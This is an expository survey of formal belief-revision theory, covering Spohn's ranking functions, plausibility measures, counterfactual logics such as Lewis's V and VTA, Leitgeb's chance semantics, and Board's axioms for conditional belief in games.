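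The AGM postulates hold for a single revision by ranks, provided any rank above 0 is enough for disbelief. In *Threshold-based belief change*, Raidl and Rott studied higher thresholds and found that most of the postulates still hold but preservation fails. The observer's conditional ranks show how this can happen. Suppose she believes a proposition only if its negation has a rank above 1. At first she believes in the army's rule, since w3 has rank 2, but has no opinion about whether the army sent Jones. Given that it did, w3 has a rank of only 1, so she no longer believes in the rule, although the supposition was compatible with everything she believed.

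### Where the numbers come from

An agent's exact ranks are harder to interpret than the claim that the agent finds one world more plausible than another. If w3 had rank 3 instead of 2, the order of the worlds would be the same, and it is hard to say what would differ. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, granted that the numbers "look arbitrary" and that appealing to vague feelings about strength of belief would be a poor answer. Economists faced a similar complaint about numerical utilities until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive them from preferences.

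Spohn replies that we can measure ranks by asking which beliefs an agent keeps when she gives up others, one after another. Giving up a belief, which the AGM theory calls contraction, suits this better than revision because it doesn't require us to choose how firmly the new belief is held. We lower the ranks of the worlds where the belief is false until the lowest of them is 0.

A single contraction reveals only the order of the ranks. Suppose the agent believes that A and D are both false, and we ask her to give up the belief that both are false. If she then stops believing that A is false, A's rank is no higher than D's.

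Two contractions in a row can reveal distances between ranks. The observer, whose ranks are 0, 1, 2 and 1, orders the worlds in the same way as a colleague whose ranks are 0, 1, 3 and 1.

1. Both give up the belief that the army did not send Jones. This lowers w2 and w3 by 1, so the observer's ranks become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the colleague's become 0, 0, 2 and 1.
2. Both now believe that the army sent Jones if and only if he is brave, because their live worlds are w1 and w2. They give up this belief as well, which lowers w3 and w4 by 1. The observer's ranks are then all 0, while the colleague's are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

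The colleague still believes that the army sends only brave men, because w3 is not live for her, but the observer has lost that belief. So two people who order the worlds in the same way can end up with different beliefs if their ranks differ.

Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, prove that an agent's dispositions to give up beliefs in sequence determine her ranks up to multiplication by a constant, so the choice of unit is arbitrary, as it is for length. They also give a complete set of laws that these dispositions must satisfy for ranks to be measured this way.

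This answers the charge that the numbers are meaningless. It is less clear that real people have ranks, because few of us have settled dispositions about what we would still believe after giving up five beliefs in a row. *New Foundations for Counterfactuals* (Huber 2014) describes a simpler measure, the number of independent and minimally reliable sources it would take to make someone give up her disbelief. It would take one such source to make the observer stop disbelieving that the army sent Jones, and two to make her stop disbelieving that it sent a coward. But these sources are idealised too, since real sources are seldom independent or equally reliable.

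### Plausibility without numbers

If we are interested only in what an agent believes on a supposition, and not in repeated revision, we need much less structure than ranks provide. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, define a plausibility measure Pl, which gives each set of worlds a value. The values need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable. The only requirements are that the empty set has the lowest value, the set of all worlds has the highest, and every set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets.

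The agent believes C given A in two cases:

1. A has the lowest plausibility.
2. "A and C" is more plausible than "A and not C".

Lewis's definition of the counterfactual in terms of comparative possibility has the same form, with "more possible" in place of "more plausible". But his comparisons come from nested spheres, so any two propositions are comparable, and each world has its own spheres.

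*First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited* (Friedman, Halpern and Koller, first published in 1996) gives the corresponding clause for ranks, which requires κ(A and C) to be lower than κ(A and not C) unless A has infinite rank. This agrees with the definition by conditional ranks. Since κ(A) is the lower of these two ranks, κ(not-C | A) is above 0 exactly when κ(A and not C) is the higher one.

Friedman and Halpern use the example of a circuit that adds binary digits to show why we might want incomparable values. Both of the circuit's outputs are wrong. A fault in component X1 alone would explain this, and so would a fault in X2 together with a fault in either of two other components. If all components are equally likely to fail, we can let the rank of a world be the number of faults in it. The agent then believes that X1 is faulty, because that explanation requires only one fault. These ranks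 can be derived from probabilities. If each component fails with a small probability ε, the probability of a particular set of n faults is close to εⁿ, and the rank is the exponent n.

But suppose the agent has no idea how the components compare in reliability. She can then say that one world is more plausible than another only if its faults are some but not all of the other's. This condition doesn't hold between any two of the three explanations, so she has no opinion about whether X1 is faulty. Unlike a ranking function, a plausibility measure can represent her state of mind.

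### When beliefs add up

Plausibility measures are general enough to include probability measures. If the measure is a probability, the agent believes C given A when C is more probable than not, given A. This causes a problem in the case of the three suspects in the theft, exactly one of whom is guilty. Let the probability of guilt be 0.4 for the gardener, 0.3 for the cook and 0.3 for the driver. The agent believes that the cook is innocent and that the driver is innocent, since each claim has a probability of 0.7. But she does not believe that both are innocent, since the probability of that is only 0.4. She also believes that the gardener is innocent, which has a probability of 0.6, although she is certain that one of the three is guilty.

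Friedman and Halpern found the condition that rules this out. For any three sets of worlds X, Y and Z, no two of which overlap:

If Pl(X ∪ Y) > Pl(Z) and Pl(X ∪ Z) > Pl(Y), then Pl(X) > Pl(Y ∪ Z).

The union X ∪ Y contains the worlds in X or Y. The suspects' probabilities violate the condition. Both premises hold, because 0.4 + 0.3 is more than 0.3, but the conclusion fails, because 0.4 is not more than 0.3 + 0.3.

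To see why the condition is enough, suppose that the agent believes C given A and also believes D given A, where A does not have the lowest plausibility. Divide the A-worlds into three sets:

- X, where C and D are both true
- Y, where C is true and D is false
- Z, where C is false

She believes C given A, so X ∪ Y is more plausible than Z. She also believes D given A. All the A-worlds where D is true are in X ∪ Z, and D is false throughout Y, so X ∪ Z is more plausible than Y. By the condition, X is more plausible than Y ∪ Z, which means that she believes "C and D" given A. Friedman and Halpern proved that the condition is also necessary.

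Ranks satisfy the condition because a union is only as plausible as its most plausible world. If X ∪ Y is more plausible than Z, and X ∪ Z is more plausible than Y, then the lowest-ranked world in the three sets must be in X, and no world in Y or Z can tie with it. Probability can violate the condition because Y and Z together can be more probable than X even when neither is alone.

If we also require the union of two sets with the lowest plausibility to have the lowest plausibility, we obtain what Friedman and Halpern call qualitative measures. They proved that a well-known set of rules for default reasoning holds for exactly these measures. The rules include the two that Lin proposed for agents who cannot compare all worlds. This result explains why people who started from preferences, ranks or extreme probabilities kept arriving at the same rules. Lewis's logic includes a stronger rule,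 CV, which holds for ranks but not for all qualitative measures.

Ranking functions and qualitative plausibility measures no longer agree once the language contains "all" and "some". Suppose an agent believes of each ticket in an infinite lottery that it will not win, but also believes that some ticket will win. If ranks represent her beliefs, no ticket wins in any world of rank 0, so she cannot believe that one will. Friedman and colleagues show that qualitative plausibility measures allow both beliefs, because with these measures she must believe every finite conjunction of her beliefs but need not believe every infinite one.

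### Ranks and Lewis's logic V

Ranks can also represent how far worlds are from the actual one. In Huber's theory, A □→ C is true if C holds in all the lowest-ranked A-worlds. This clause depends only on the order of the ranks, so their numerical values don't affect which counterfactuals are true in a model. We can therefore expect the resulting logic to be close to Lewis's basic logic V. Lewis showed that every formula that is unprovable in V is false in some finite model, and in a finite model we can turn spheres into ranks by numbering them outwards from 0.

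Huber concluded that V is sound and complete for this semantics, but his treatment of impossible antecedents makes the logic slightly stronger than V. Lewis counts every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as true. When A has infinite rank, Huber's definition instead makes A □→ C true only if C holds in all the A-worlds. This makes □A ⊃ A valid, where □A is short for ¬A □→ A. If A is false at the actual world, then there are ¬A-worlds, and A holds in none of them, so ¬A □→ A is false. □A ⊃ A is not a theorem of V, and it corresponds to Lewis's condition that every world lies in one of its own spheres.

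Eric Raidl later worked out the logic of several conditionals defined from ranks. With impossible antecedents treated as Huber treats them, the logic is V with two more axioms, by which whatever is necessary is true and whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Raidl also recovered Lewis's family of logics, including V itself, by slightly generalising the definition of a ranking function. Some such change is unavoidable if we follow Lewis on impossible antecedents, because a ranking function always gives some world rank 0. This ensures that some world is accessible, which V does not guarantee. Raidl interprets accepting one of these conditionals as having a conditional belief, so Lewis's logics apply to belief as well as to counterfactuals.

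Huber also connects the two subjects more directly, with a principle he calls the Royal Rule. Under this rule, if an ideal agent knows only that the closest A-worlds are at distance n from the actual world, A should have rank n for her. For example, if all I know is that the plate would break if I dropped it, I should believe that it will break given that I drop it. Lewis had proposed a similar principle for chance, by which someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

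The Royal Rule applies only to someone who lacks the relevant factual knowledge. We know that somebody killed Kennedy, so we can still accept the indicative about Oswald and Kennedy and reject the counterfactual.

Huber derives from the Royal Rule the claim that distances between worlds have the structure of ranks. An ideal agent's disbelief should follow a ranking function, and her ranks conditional on the facts about distance must match those distances. But Huber leaves the justification of the rule for later work and admits that without it, his account would only move the reliance on intuition elsewhere.

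The rule also conflicts with centring, even in its weak form. If the actual world always has distance 0, then any A at a distance above 0 is false. An agent who learned that A was at distance 3 would therefore be certain that A was false, and would have to give it an infinite rank instead of the 3 that the rule requires. Huber therefore gives up centring for counterfactuals, a principle that also has no place in the logic of belief.

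### Counterfactuals and chance

In *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, Leitgeb (2012) bases the truth of counterfactuals on objective chance instead of distance between worlds. A □→ C is true at a world if the chance of C given A is very high there. "If I struck the match, it would light" can therefore be true even if there is a tiny chance that it wouldn't. For Lewis, it is false if the match stays unlit in even one of the closest worlds where I strike it.

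A threshold such as 0.95 would bring back the problem with conjunctions, since two consequents that each have a chance of 0.95 may have a joint chance of only 0.9. Leitgeb treats meeting such a threshold as approximate truth and requires a conditional chance of 1 for truth. Even a chance of 1 allows exceptions. If we tossed a fair coin forever, the chance of at least one tail would be 1, although an endless run of heads is possible.

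Huber notes that Leitgeb's semantics also has V as its logic. Centring fails because the actual world may itself be an exception, where I strike the match and it does not light. Two weaker principles remain, in which ⊤ stands for any logical truth:

- (A □→ C) ⊃ (⊤ □→ (A ⊃ C))
- (⊤ □→ (A ∧ C)) ⊃ (A □→ C)

Both principles make sense for belief if we read "⊤ □→" as "the agent believes". If she believes C given A, then she believes A ⊃ C, which is the AGM postulate of inclusion. If she believes both A and C, then she believes C given A, which is a special case of preservation. So when we drop centring from the logic of counterfactuals, what remains matches principles already in the theory of belief revision.

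Leitgeb's approach has the advantage that science already uses chance, whereas Huber takes distance between worlds as basic. But Leitgeb needs chances conditional on antecedents that have zero chance. We cannot define these as ratios, so Leitgeb has to take conditional chances as basic, much as Stalnaker did with conditional probabilities in 1970.

Leitgeb also distinguishes how acceptable a counterfactual is from how strongly one believes that it is true. Suppose I am certain that a coin is fair. The chance of heads given a toss is 1/2, so "if I tossed it, it would land heads" is acceptable to degree 1/2 as a basis for conditional bets. But the counterfactual is true only if this chance is very high, and I am certain that it is not, so my degree of belief that the counterfactual is true is 0. Leitgeb proves that the two degrees can always agree only if the world is deterministic, a result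 similar to Lewis's theorem about indicatives.

The difference hardly matters for plain assertion, because a speaker who asserts only counterfactuals that are nearly certain in one sense will rarely go wrong in the other. If "very high" means at least 0.95, an acceptability of at least 0.9975 guarantees a degree of belief of at least 0.95, and a degree of belief of at least 0.95 guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.9025.

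## Players who revise their beliefs, from Stalnaker's models to Board's axioms

Grove's spheres and Spohn's ranks describe a single agent. In a game, each player must also consider what the others believe and how they would revise those beliefs. Game theorists needed conditional belief because a player's best choice can depend on what someone would believe after a move he had been certain nobody would make.

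### Moves that nobody expected

A strategy specifies a choice for every point in a game where a player might have to move, even points that she is certain the game will not reach. To judge whether the choice at some point is rational, we need to know what she would believe if the game reached that point. Bayes' rule gives us those beliefs unless she assigned the moves leading there probability zero. In that case, as *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) explains, reaching that point shows that her earlier belief was false, so she has to revise it.

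Economists most often use a model that Robert Aumann introduced in 1976. In it, an information partition divides the worlds into groups, and a player knows whatever is true throughout the group that contains the actual world. She is never wrong, so she never has anything to revise. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker notes that if his own models required all beliefs to be true, players could be certain only of necessary truths and of facts about their own minds. They could be certain that an opponent was rational only if that was a necessary truth.

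False beliefs matter for backward induction, which works out a game from its last move to its first. Suppose Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or go on. At the last move, Ann does best to stop. At each earlier move, going on is better only if the other player then goes on too. Bob expects Ann to stop at the last move, so he would stop at his, and Ann, expecting this, stops at once. Players have common knowledge of rationality when they are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on. Philip Reny showed in 1993, as Board reports, that the possibility of belief change undermines game theorists' long-held view that such knowledge leads Ann to stop at once. If Ann goes on at her first move, Bob has to give up something he believed about her. He may decide that she is not rational and will go on again, in which case he should go on too. If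 Ann expects this reaction, it is rational for her to go on at her first move.

Backward induction therefore needs an assumption about how players revise their beliefs. In *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, Clausing (2004) finds that a true common belief in rationality before the game starts is not enough, and adds a condition on what players believe during the game. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, Perea (2004) assumes that players never stop believing that their opponents choose optimally. After a surprise, they instead make the smallest possible change to their beliefs about what their opponents want.

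### A two-move game

Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, holds that whether a choice is rational depends on both the players' beliefs and their policies for revising them. His models of 1996 and 1998 therefore give each player a plausibility order instead of an information partition.

The following game shows why the order matters even among worlds that a player has ruled out. Ann can stop, and then she and Bob get £2 each. Or she can go on by hiding a marble in her left or right hand, and Bob, who can't see which, has to guess. If he guesses correctly, he gets £3 and she gets nothing; otherwise she gets £3 and he gets nothing. Bob thinks that Ann has no idea how he would guess. Going on would then be worth only £1.50 to her on average, so he is certain that she will stop.

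There are three worlds, one for each thing Ann can do. Bob might rank them in either of these ways, where 1 is the most plausible:

| World | What Ann does | Left-first order | Right-first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | stops | 1 | 1 |
| Left | hides the marble in her left hand | 2 | 3 |
| Right | hides the marble in her right hand | 3 | 2 |

Bob's initial beliefs are the same with both orders, because Stop is his only live world. But if Ann goes on, he believes that the marble is in her left hand and guesses left with the left-first order, whereas he guesses right with the right-first order. His initial probabilities can't determine his guess, since Left and Right both have a probability of zero. Stalnaker's 1996 paper contains an abstract example with the same structure, in which a player believes that x is the actual world and gives y priority over z.

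Bob's order matters to Ann too. If she knows he has the left-first order, she should hide the marble in her right hand and collect £3, and Bob's belief that she will stop is then false. Her best move depends on what he would believe if she made a move he has ruled out. The order represents what her move would be evidence for, and Stalnaker warned against confusing this with what the move would cause.

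If Bob found Left and Right equally plausible, the order alone would not determine his guess. Stalnaker therefore adds probabilities. After a surprise, a player considers only the most plausible worlds compatible with it and uses their relative probabilities. This is equivalent to what economists call a lexicographic probability system, a list of probability measures from which the player uses the first that gives the evidence a positive probability.

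Plausibility orders are still used for this purpose. The algorithm in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) must assign beliefs to players at points that the game reaches with probability zero. It uses a plausibility order to compare the sequences of moves that could have led there, and gives positive probability only to the most plausible.

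### Board's language

Stalnaker described his models without a formal language, as economists usually do. Halpern (1999), in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, points out that working directly with sets of worlds is often simpler and can express more. But this approach leaves unclear what a world is, and Aumann himself asked, "What are the states?" A world has to specify what every player believes, and the model defines beliefs in terms of worlds, which seems circular.

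Board's answer, in the working paper of 2002 that he published in 2004, is to start from a language. A world then has to settle only the truth value of each formula. The simplest formulas express basic facts, such as "Ann stops". If A and C are formulas and i is a player, the following are formulas too:

- ¬A and A ∧ C
- B_i A, which means that i believes A
- B_i^A C, which means that i believes C given A

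These rules also apply to the formulas they produce, so the language can describe beliefs about other players' conditional beliefs. Let G be "Ann goes on" and L be "the marble is in her left hand". When Ann hides the marble in her right hand to exploit Bob's left-first order, she acts on her belief that Bob would believe L on learning G, written B_Ann B_Bob^G L.

Board argues that the lack of formulas for repeated revision is harmless in games where players forget nothing, because each new observation then entails all the earlier ones. We need only assume that learning A, and then something that entails A, has the same result as learning the stronger proposition directly. Spohn's bold rule, his cautious rule and his ranking functions all satisfy this assumption.

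Board calls his models belief revision structures. Each consists of a set of worlds, a truth value for every basic fact at every world, and a plausibility order for each player at each world. The worlds that appear in player i's order at w are the ones conceivable to i at w. The truth condition for conditional belief is:

B_i^A C is true at w if C is true in all the most plausible A-worlds that are conceivable to i at w.

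To evaluate B_i C, we consider the most plausible of all the conceivable worlds. If no A-world is conceivable, the player trivially believes everything given A. Unlike Grove's spheres, the plausibility orders can differ from world to world, so Ann can be unsure which order Bob has.

### The axioms of BRS

Board's basic system, BRS, has six axioms and three rules. They are the same for every player, so the table omits the subscripts. Board writes the material conditional as ⇒, and ⊤ stands for any tautology.

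| Name | In symbols | In words | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taut | every tautology | The truths of propositional logic hold. | Closure, jointly with Dist, MP and RE |
| Dist | (B^A C ∧ B^A(C ⇒ D)) ⇒ B^A D | She believes what follows from her beliefs. | Closure |
| Triv | B C ⇔ B^⊤ C | Trivial information changes nothing. | A consequence of the postulates |
| Succ | B^A A | Given A, she believes A. | Success |
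| IE(a) | B^A C ⇒ (B^(A ∧ C) D ⇔ B^A D) | Adding what she already believes given A changes nothing. | Follows from Conjunction 1 and 2 with Consistency |
| IE(b) | ¬B^A ¬C ⇒ (B^(A ∧ C) D ⇔ (B^A D ∨ B^A(C ⇒ D))) | If C is compatible with her beliefs given A, she simply adds it to them. | Conjunction 1 and 2 and, with Triv, Inclusion and Preservation |
| MP | From A and A ⇒ C, infer C. | Modus ponens | Closure |
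| RE | From C, infer B^A C. | She believes every theorem, given anything. | Closure |
| LE | From A ⇔ C, infer B^A D ⇔ B^C D. | The wording of the condition does not matter. | Congruence |

IE stands for "informational economy", the idea that we should not change our beliefs more than new evidence requires. *Revisable Justified Belief* (Baltag, Renne and Smets, 2015) omits "B^A D ∨" from IE(b). This makes no difference, because anyone who believes D given A also believes C ⇒ D given A.

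IE(b) is valid for the same reason that Grove's spheres satisfy Conjunction 1 and 2.

### Four conditions on the orders

Board considers four conditions on a player's orders:

- **R1:** Her order at each world is complete and transitive on the worlds conceivable to her there.
- **R2:** The order is well-founded, so any set that contains a conceivable world has a most plausible one.
- **R3:** She has the same order at every world conceivable to her.
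- **R4:** The actual world is always conceivable to her.

R2 is the stronger form of the limit assumption, the one that covers every set of worlds. Board chose it so that he could describe the structures without referring to the language.

R3, absoluteness, corresponds to the two introspection principles, by which a player is right about her own conditional beliefs whatever she supposes. If her order is the same at every conceivable world, her conditional beliefs are too, so she cannot be mistaken about them there. These principles also imply that a player who learns something new remembers what she believed before. Board thinks this is inappropriate for some problems, such as the absent-minded driver, who reaches an exit and cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

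R4 corresponds to the weak consistency axiom, A ⇒ ¬B^A ⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction. Under this axiom, if A is true, the player's beliefs given A are consistent.

Board proved that each of these systems is sound and complete for the structures that satisfy the conditions beside it:

| System | Axioms | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BRS | those in the table above | R1, R2 |
| BRSI | BRS and the introspection principles | R1, R2, R3 |
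| BRSC | BRS and weak consistency | R1, R2, R4 |
| BRSIC | BRS, the introspection principles and weak consistency | R1, R2, R3, R4 |

A fifth theorem extends all four systems to common belief. There is common belief in A when everyone believes A, everyone believes that everyone believes A, and so on. Game theorists often assume common belief that the players are rational.

When all four conditions hold, the worlds divide into groups for each player, and a single order of the worlds in each group gives the same truth values as a separate order for each world. These structures are almost exactly Stalnaker's models, with the order written in reverse. BRSIC therefore supplies the axioms that Stalnaker's models lacked.

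### How the completeness proof works

Board follows the standard method and builds a structure for any formula whose negation is not provable in BRS. Each world is a consistent set of formulas, made as large as possible from a limited stock that Board builds from parts of the original formula.

He then defines the orders. At the world S, T is at least as plausible as U if some formula A belongs to both T and U, and T contains every C for which B^A C is in S. In other words, T and U are both A-worlds, and everything the player believes at S given A is true in T.

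The axioms ensure that we can compare any two conceivable worlds in this way. Suppose T contains everything the player believes given A, and U contains everything she believes given C. The formula "A or C" is true in both worlds. There are two cases:

- Given "A or C", she believes that A is false. She then believes C, so by IE(a) her beliefs given "A or C" are the same as her beliefs given C. They are all true in U, so U is at least as plausible as T.
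- Given "A or C", she does not believe that A is false. By IE(b), whatever she believes given "A or C" she also believes given A. It is therefore true in T, and T is at least as plausible as U.

A similar argument shows that the order is transitive. Because the construction uses only finitely many formulas, there are only finitely many worlds, so R2 holds automatically. Board finishes by proving that each part of the original formula is true at exactly the worlds that contain it.

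### The canonical structure and its endless descent

Board also constructs a much larger structure, called the canonical structure. It has a world for every maximal consistent set of formulas of the language, and so for every combination of facts, beliefs and policies for revision that BRS allows. This is useful when players try to explain each other's moves as rational, because a smaller structure might leave out the beliefs that would make a surprising move rational.

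The canonical structure satisfies R1 but not R2. Board's counterexample is an agent who may be unaware of her own beliefs. Let A be any fact, and consider these worlds:

- In T1, A is false.
- In T2, A is true, but she does not believe A.
- In T3, A is true and she believes it, but she does not believe that she believes it.
- In T4, she believes that she believes A, but does not believe that she believes that she believes it.

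At some world of the canonical structure, the agent finds T2 more plausible than T1, T3 more plausible than T2, and so on without end, so the set of worlds T1, T2, T3, ... has no most plausible member.

This does not affect the truth of any formula, because whenever a formula is true in some conceivable world, there is still a most plausible world where it is true. So BRS is sound and complete for the canonical structure as well. But the formulas that describe the endless sequence are consistent in BRS, and no structure satisfying R2 can make them all true at one world. With R2, BRS is therefore complete but not strongly complete, like Stalnaker's C2.

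The canonical structure is consistent with a theorem by Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler, among others, that no structure can represent every set of possibilities a player might have in mind. This is because Board's players have beliefs about formulas, and many sets of worlds correspond to no formula.

### Consistency and other people's beliefs

BRS has no counterpart to AGM's consistency postulate, which requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent after revision by any consistent A. Board leaves it out for two reasons. Whether a formula is consistent depends on which axioms we have adopted, so an axiom that mentioned consistency would be circular. AGM avoids the circularity because it describes beliefs from outside the language that expresses them. The postulate would also require every structure to contain a world for each consistent formula, and Board finds it artificial to restrict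 the worlds by referring to the language that describes them.

Weak consistency is enough for ordinary games because what players learn in them is always true. When Bob sees Ann go on, she has gone on in the actual world, which is conceivable to him by R4. So there is a most plausible world where she goes on, and he has consistent beliefs about where the marble is.

An agent still believes everything under a condition that is inconceivable to her. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) addresses a similar problem, about conditions that agents know to be false, by adding selection functions like Stalnaker's to plausibility models.

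With a single language, the condition in B_i^A C can be about someone's beliefs. Suppose Ann goes on, and one of her friends reveals that she expects Bob to guess left. Bob should then conclude that the marble is in her right hand. To express this, we need a formula for his beliefs given "G and B_Ann B_Bob^G L". Friedman and Halpern's logic of belief change has no such formula because it uses separate languages for facts and beliefs.

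### Knowledge that no truth can overturn

Economists often make assumptions about what players know. True belief is not enough for knowledge, since a belief may be true by luck. In his 1996 paper, Stalnaker draws on a proposal by Keith Lehrer and other philosophers that a person who knows something has a justification that no further evidence could defeat. In Stalnaker's version, an agent knows A if A is true, she believes A, and she would still believe A given any true information. Friedman and Halpern mention that Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham also studied knowledge as belief that is stable in this way.

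Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets give an example of a true belief that fails the test, in a chapter of *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, edited by Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008). A coin lies heads up under a cover. Alice believes that it lies heads up and that Bob has not looked at it, but in fact he has. From most to least plausible, she ranks the worlds as follows:

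1. Heads, and Bob has not looked.
2. Tails, and Bob has not looked.
3. Heads, and Bob has looked. This is the actual world.
4. Tails, and Bob has looked.

Now suppose Alice learns that if the coin lies heads up, Bob knows that it does. This is true, but it rules out the first world, so she switches to the second and wrongly concludes that the coin lies tails up. Her original belief was therefore not knowledge.

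In terms of the plausibility order, an agent knows A at w if A is true at w and at every world at least as plausible as w. She then still believes A given any true information, because true information doesn't rule out w, so the most plausible worlds left are at least as plausible as w. If A is false at some world x at least as plausible as w, she would stop believing A given that the actual world is either w or x.

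Stalnaker notes that the logic of this kind of knowledge is S4.3. If an agent knows something, it is true and she knows that she knows it, but she may not know something without knowing that she doesn't know it. In the example, Alice does not know that the coin lies heads up, although she believes that she knows it. Aumann's partitions do not allow this, because in them a player always knows what she does not know.

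Board could not find a finite set of axioms for this knowledge. To translate Stalnaker's definition directly, he would need an infinitely long axiom with a clause for every formula that might be true. He suggested using only one half of the definition:

K A ⇒ (A ∧ (D ⇒ B^D A))

K A means that the agent knows A. Board left open whether BRS with this axiom is sound and complete. It is not if the axiom is taken literally, because the axiom only limits what an agent can know. It is therefore compatible with her knowing nothing, whereas by Stalnaker's definition she knows at least every tautology.

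No axiom could define this knowledge in terms of conditional belief alone. Suppose an introspective agent ranks three worlds. The first and third agree on all basic facts, and A is true in both but false in the second. Because she also has the same conditional beliefs in every world, the same formulas of Board's language are true in the first and third. But under her ranking, she knows A in the first world and not in the third.

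Baltag and Smets therefore add an operator, which they call safe belief, for truth in all the worlds at least as plausible as the actual one. They reserve "knowledge" for what is true in every world conceivable to the agent. In their chapter, they give complete axioms for safe belief, conditional belief and this stronger knowledge together, and present these as the solution to Board's open problem. Their axioms do solve the larger problem of axiomatising Stalnaker's knowledge, although not with the axiom Board suggested.

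### Conditional probabilities and Burgess's models

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi represent revision by conditional probability systems instead of plausibility orders. A player has a separate probability measure for each event she might observe, including events that she initially thinks have no chance of happening. A chain rule connects these measures. If E entails D and D entails C, then

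P(E | C) = P(E | D) × P(D | C)

In the marble game, let C be the certain event that the game starts, D "Ann goes on" and E "the marble is in her left hand". Bob gives D probability zero given C, so the rule requires only that E also have probability zero given C. It does not constrain P(E | D), just as Bob's initial beliefs were compatible with both plausibility orders.

These systems can represent degrees of belief, which Board's language cannot. But they build in introspection, and their conditions can only be observable events, so they cannot describe what Bob would believe if he learned Ann's beliefs. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision* (Baltag and Smets 2008) combines the two approaches to some extent, giving complete axioms for conditional belief, knowledge and safe belief in finite models based on conditional probability.

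Battigalli and Siniscalchi used their systems to explain forward induction, in which players look for a rational explanation of past moves. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2002), they define strong belief as belief that a player keeps as long as the evidence is compatible with it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational and she goes on, he will conclude that she expects him to guess wrong, not that she has blundered. He will then look for the marble in the hand she thinks he would overlook. In *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games* (2014), Perea studies forward and backward induction within the theory of belief revision.

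Board describes his models as "essentially a multi-agent version" of those that Burgess used for conditionals in 1981. R1 corresponds to Burgess's requirements that the order be transitive and connected, R2 to Lewis's limit assumption, R3 to absoluteness and R4 to total reflexivity. Board nevertheless considers the axioms of conditional logic "very different" from those of belief revision, though he does not translate either set into the notation of the other.

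## Conditional doxastic logic and Lewis's system VTA

Board called the axioms of conditional logic and belief revision "very different" without translating one set into the notation of the other. Later logicians made the translation and found that the conditional beliefs of an introspective agent obey VTA, one of Lewis's systems. They worked with conditional doxastic ("about belief") logic, which Baltag and Smets introduced in *Conditional doxastic models* (2006) and developed in *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008). This logic has the same theorems as BRSIC, the strongest of Board's four systems.

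### Belief and knowledge from one operator

Baltag and Smets's models give each agent two relations between worlds, a plausibility order and a relation of indistinguishability. Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent if what she knows leaves both open, and this relation divides the worlds into groups. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets 2015) defines the models so that the plausibility order compares only worlds in the same group, and every non-empty set of worlds within a group has most plausible members. B_i^A C has the same truth condition as in Board's models, with the worlds in the agent's group as the conceivable ones.

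For example, in the marble game Ann either stops or goes on by hiding a marble in her left or right hand, so there are three worlds, Stop, Left and Right. Before the game, Bob cannot distinguish any of them, and with his left-first order he ranks them Stop, Left, Right, from most to least plausible. Ann knows what she will do, so each world is a group of its own for her. Bob believes that she will stop but does not know it. He knows that Ann knows what she will do, because she knows it in all three worlds.

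The language needs no separate operators for belief and knowledge, because conditional belief can define both:

- BA is short for B^⊤ A.
- KA, "the agent knows A", is short for B^(¬A) ⊥.

By the second definition, an agent knows A if she believes a contradiction given ¬A. This happens only when she has no ¬A-worlds to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditional Doxastic Logic* reports Baltag and Smets's theorem that B^(¬A) ⊥ is true at w exactly when A is true in every world the agent cannot distinguish from w. Bob does not believe a contradiction when he supposes that Ann goes on, so he does not know that she will stop.

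Stalnaker defined necessity in the same way in 1968, as ¬A > A. An agent always believes ¬A given ¬A, so if she also believes A given ¬A, she believes a contradiction given ¬A. B^(¬A) A and B^(¬A) ⊥ are therefore equivalent, and Baltag and Smets note that this corresponds to Stalnaker's definition. The only difference is in the models. When the antecedent is impossible, Stalnaker's function selects the absurd world, whereas here there is no world to select.

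Girlando and colleagues point out that an agent knows A in this sense exactly when she believes A given every condition. If no ¬A-world is accessible to her, no condition can make her consider one. Conversely, if she believes A given every condition, she believes it given ¬A, which is the definition of knowledge. They also warn against reading "given A" as "given that she knows A". Given that Ann goes on, Bob believes that she goes on, but he does not believe that he knows it, because the condition changes which worlds he considers but not what he knows in those worlds.

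### Spheres for several agents

Girlando and colleagues replace the order and the indistinguishability relation with Lewis's spheres. Each agent has a system of nested, non-empty spheres around each world. B_i^A C is true at w when agent i's spheres around w satisfy Lewis's truth condition for the counterfactual.

The spheres must satisfy total reflexivity, meaning that each world lies in one of its own spheres, and absoluteness, meaning that each world has the same spheres as every world they contain. Any collection of spheres around a world must also have a smallest member, which is a form of the limit assumption.

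In the marble game, Bob's spheres around every world are {Stop}, {Stop, Left} and {Stop, Left, Right}. Ann's only sphere around Left is {Left}, and her only sphere around Right is {Right}. Her spheres differ from world to world, but absoluteness still holds because she cannot reach Right from Left.

Following Lewis, Dalmonte and Girlando (2022) observe in *Comparative plausibility in neighbourhood models* that, for a single agent, we could require the same spheres at every world without changing which formulas are valid. With more than one agent, this requirement would be too strong. If Ann had the same spheres at Left and Right, she would know the same things at both, so she could not know where she had put the marble.

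Spheres also give short truth conditions for the two defined operators. An agent believes A if A is true throughout at least one of her spheres, and she knows A if it is true throughout all of them.

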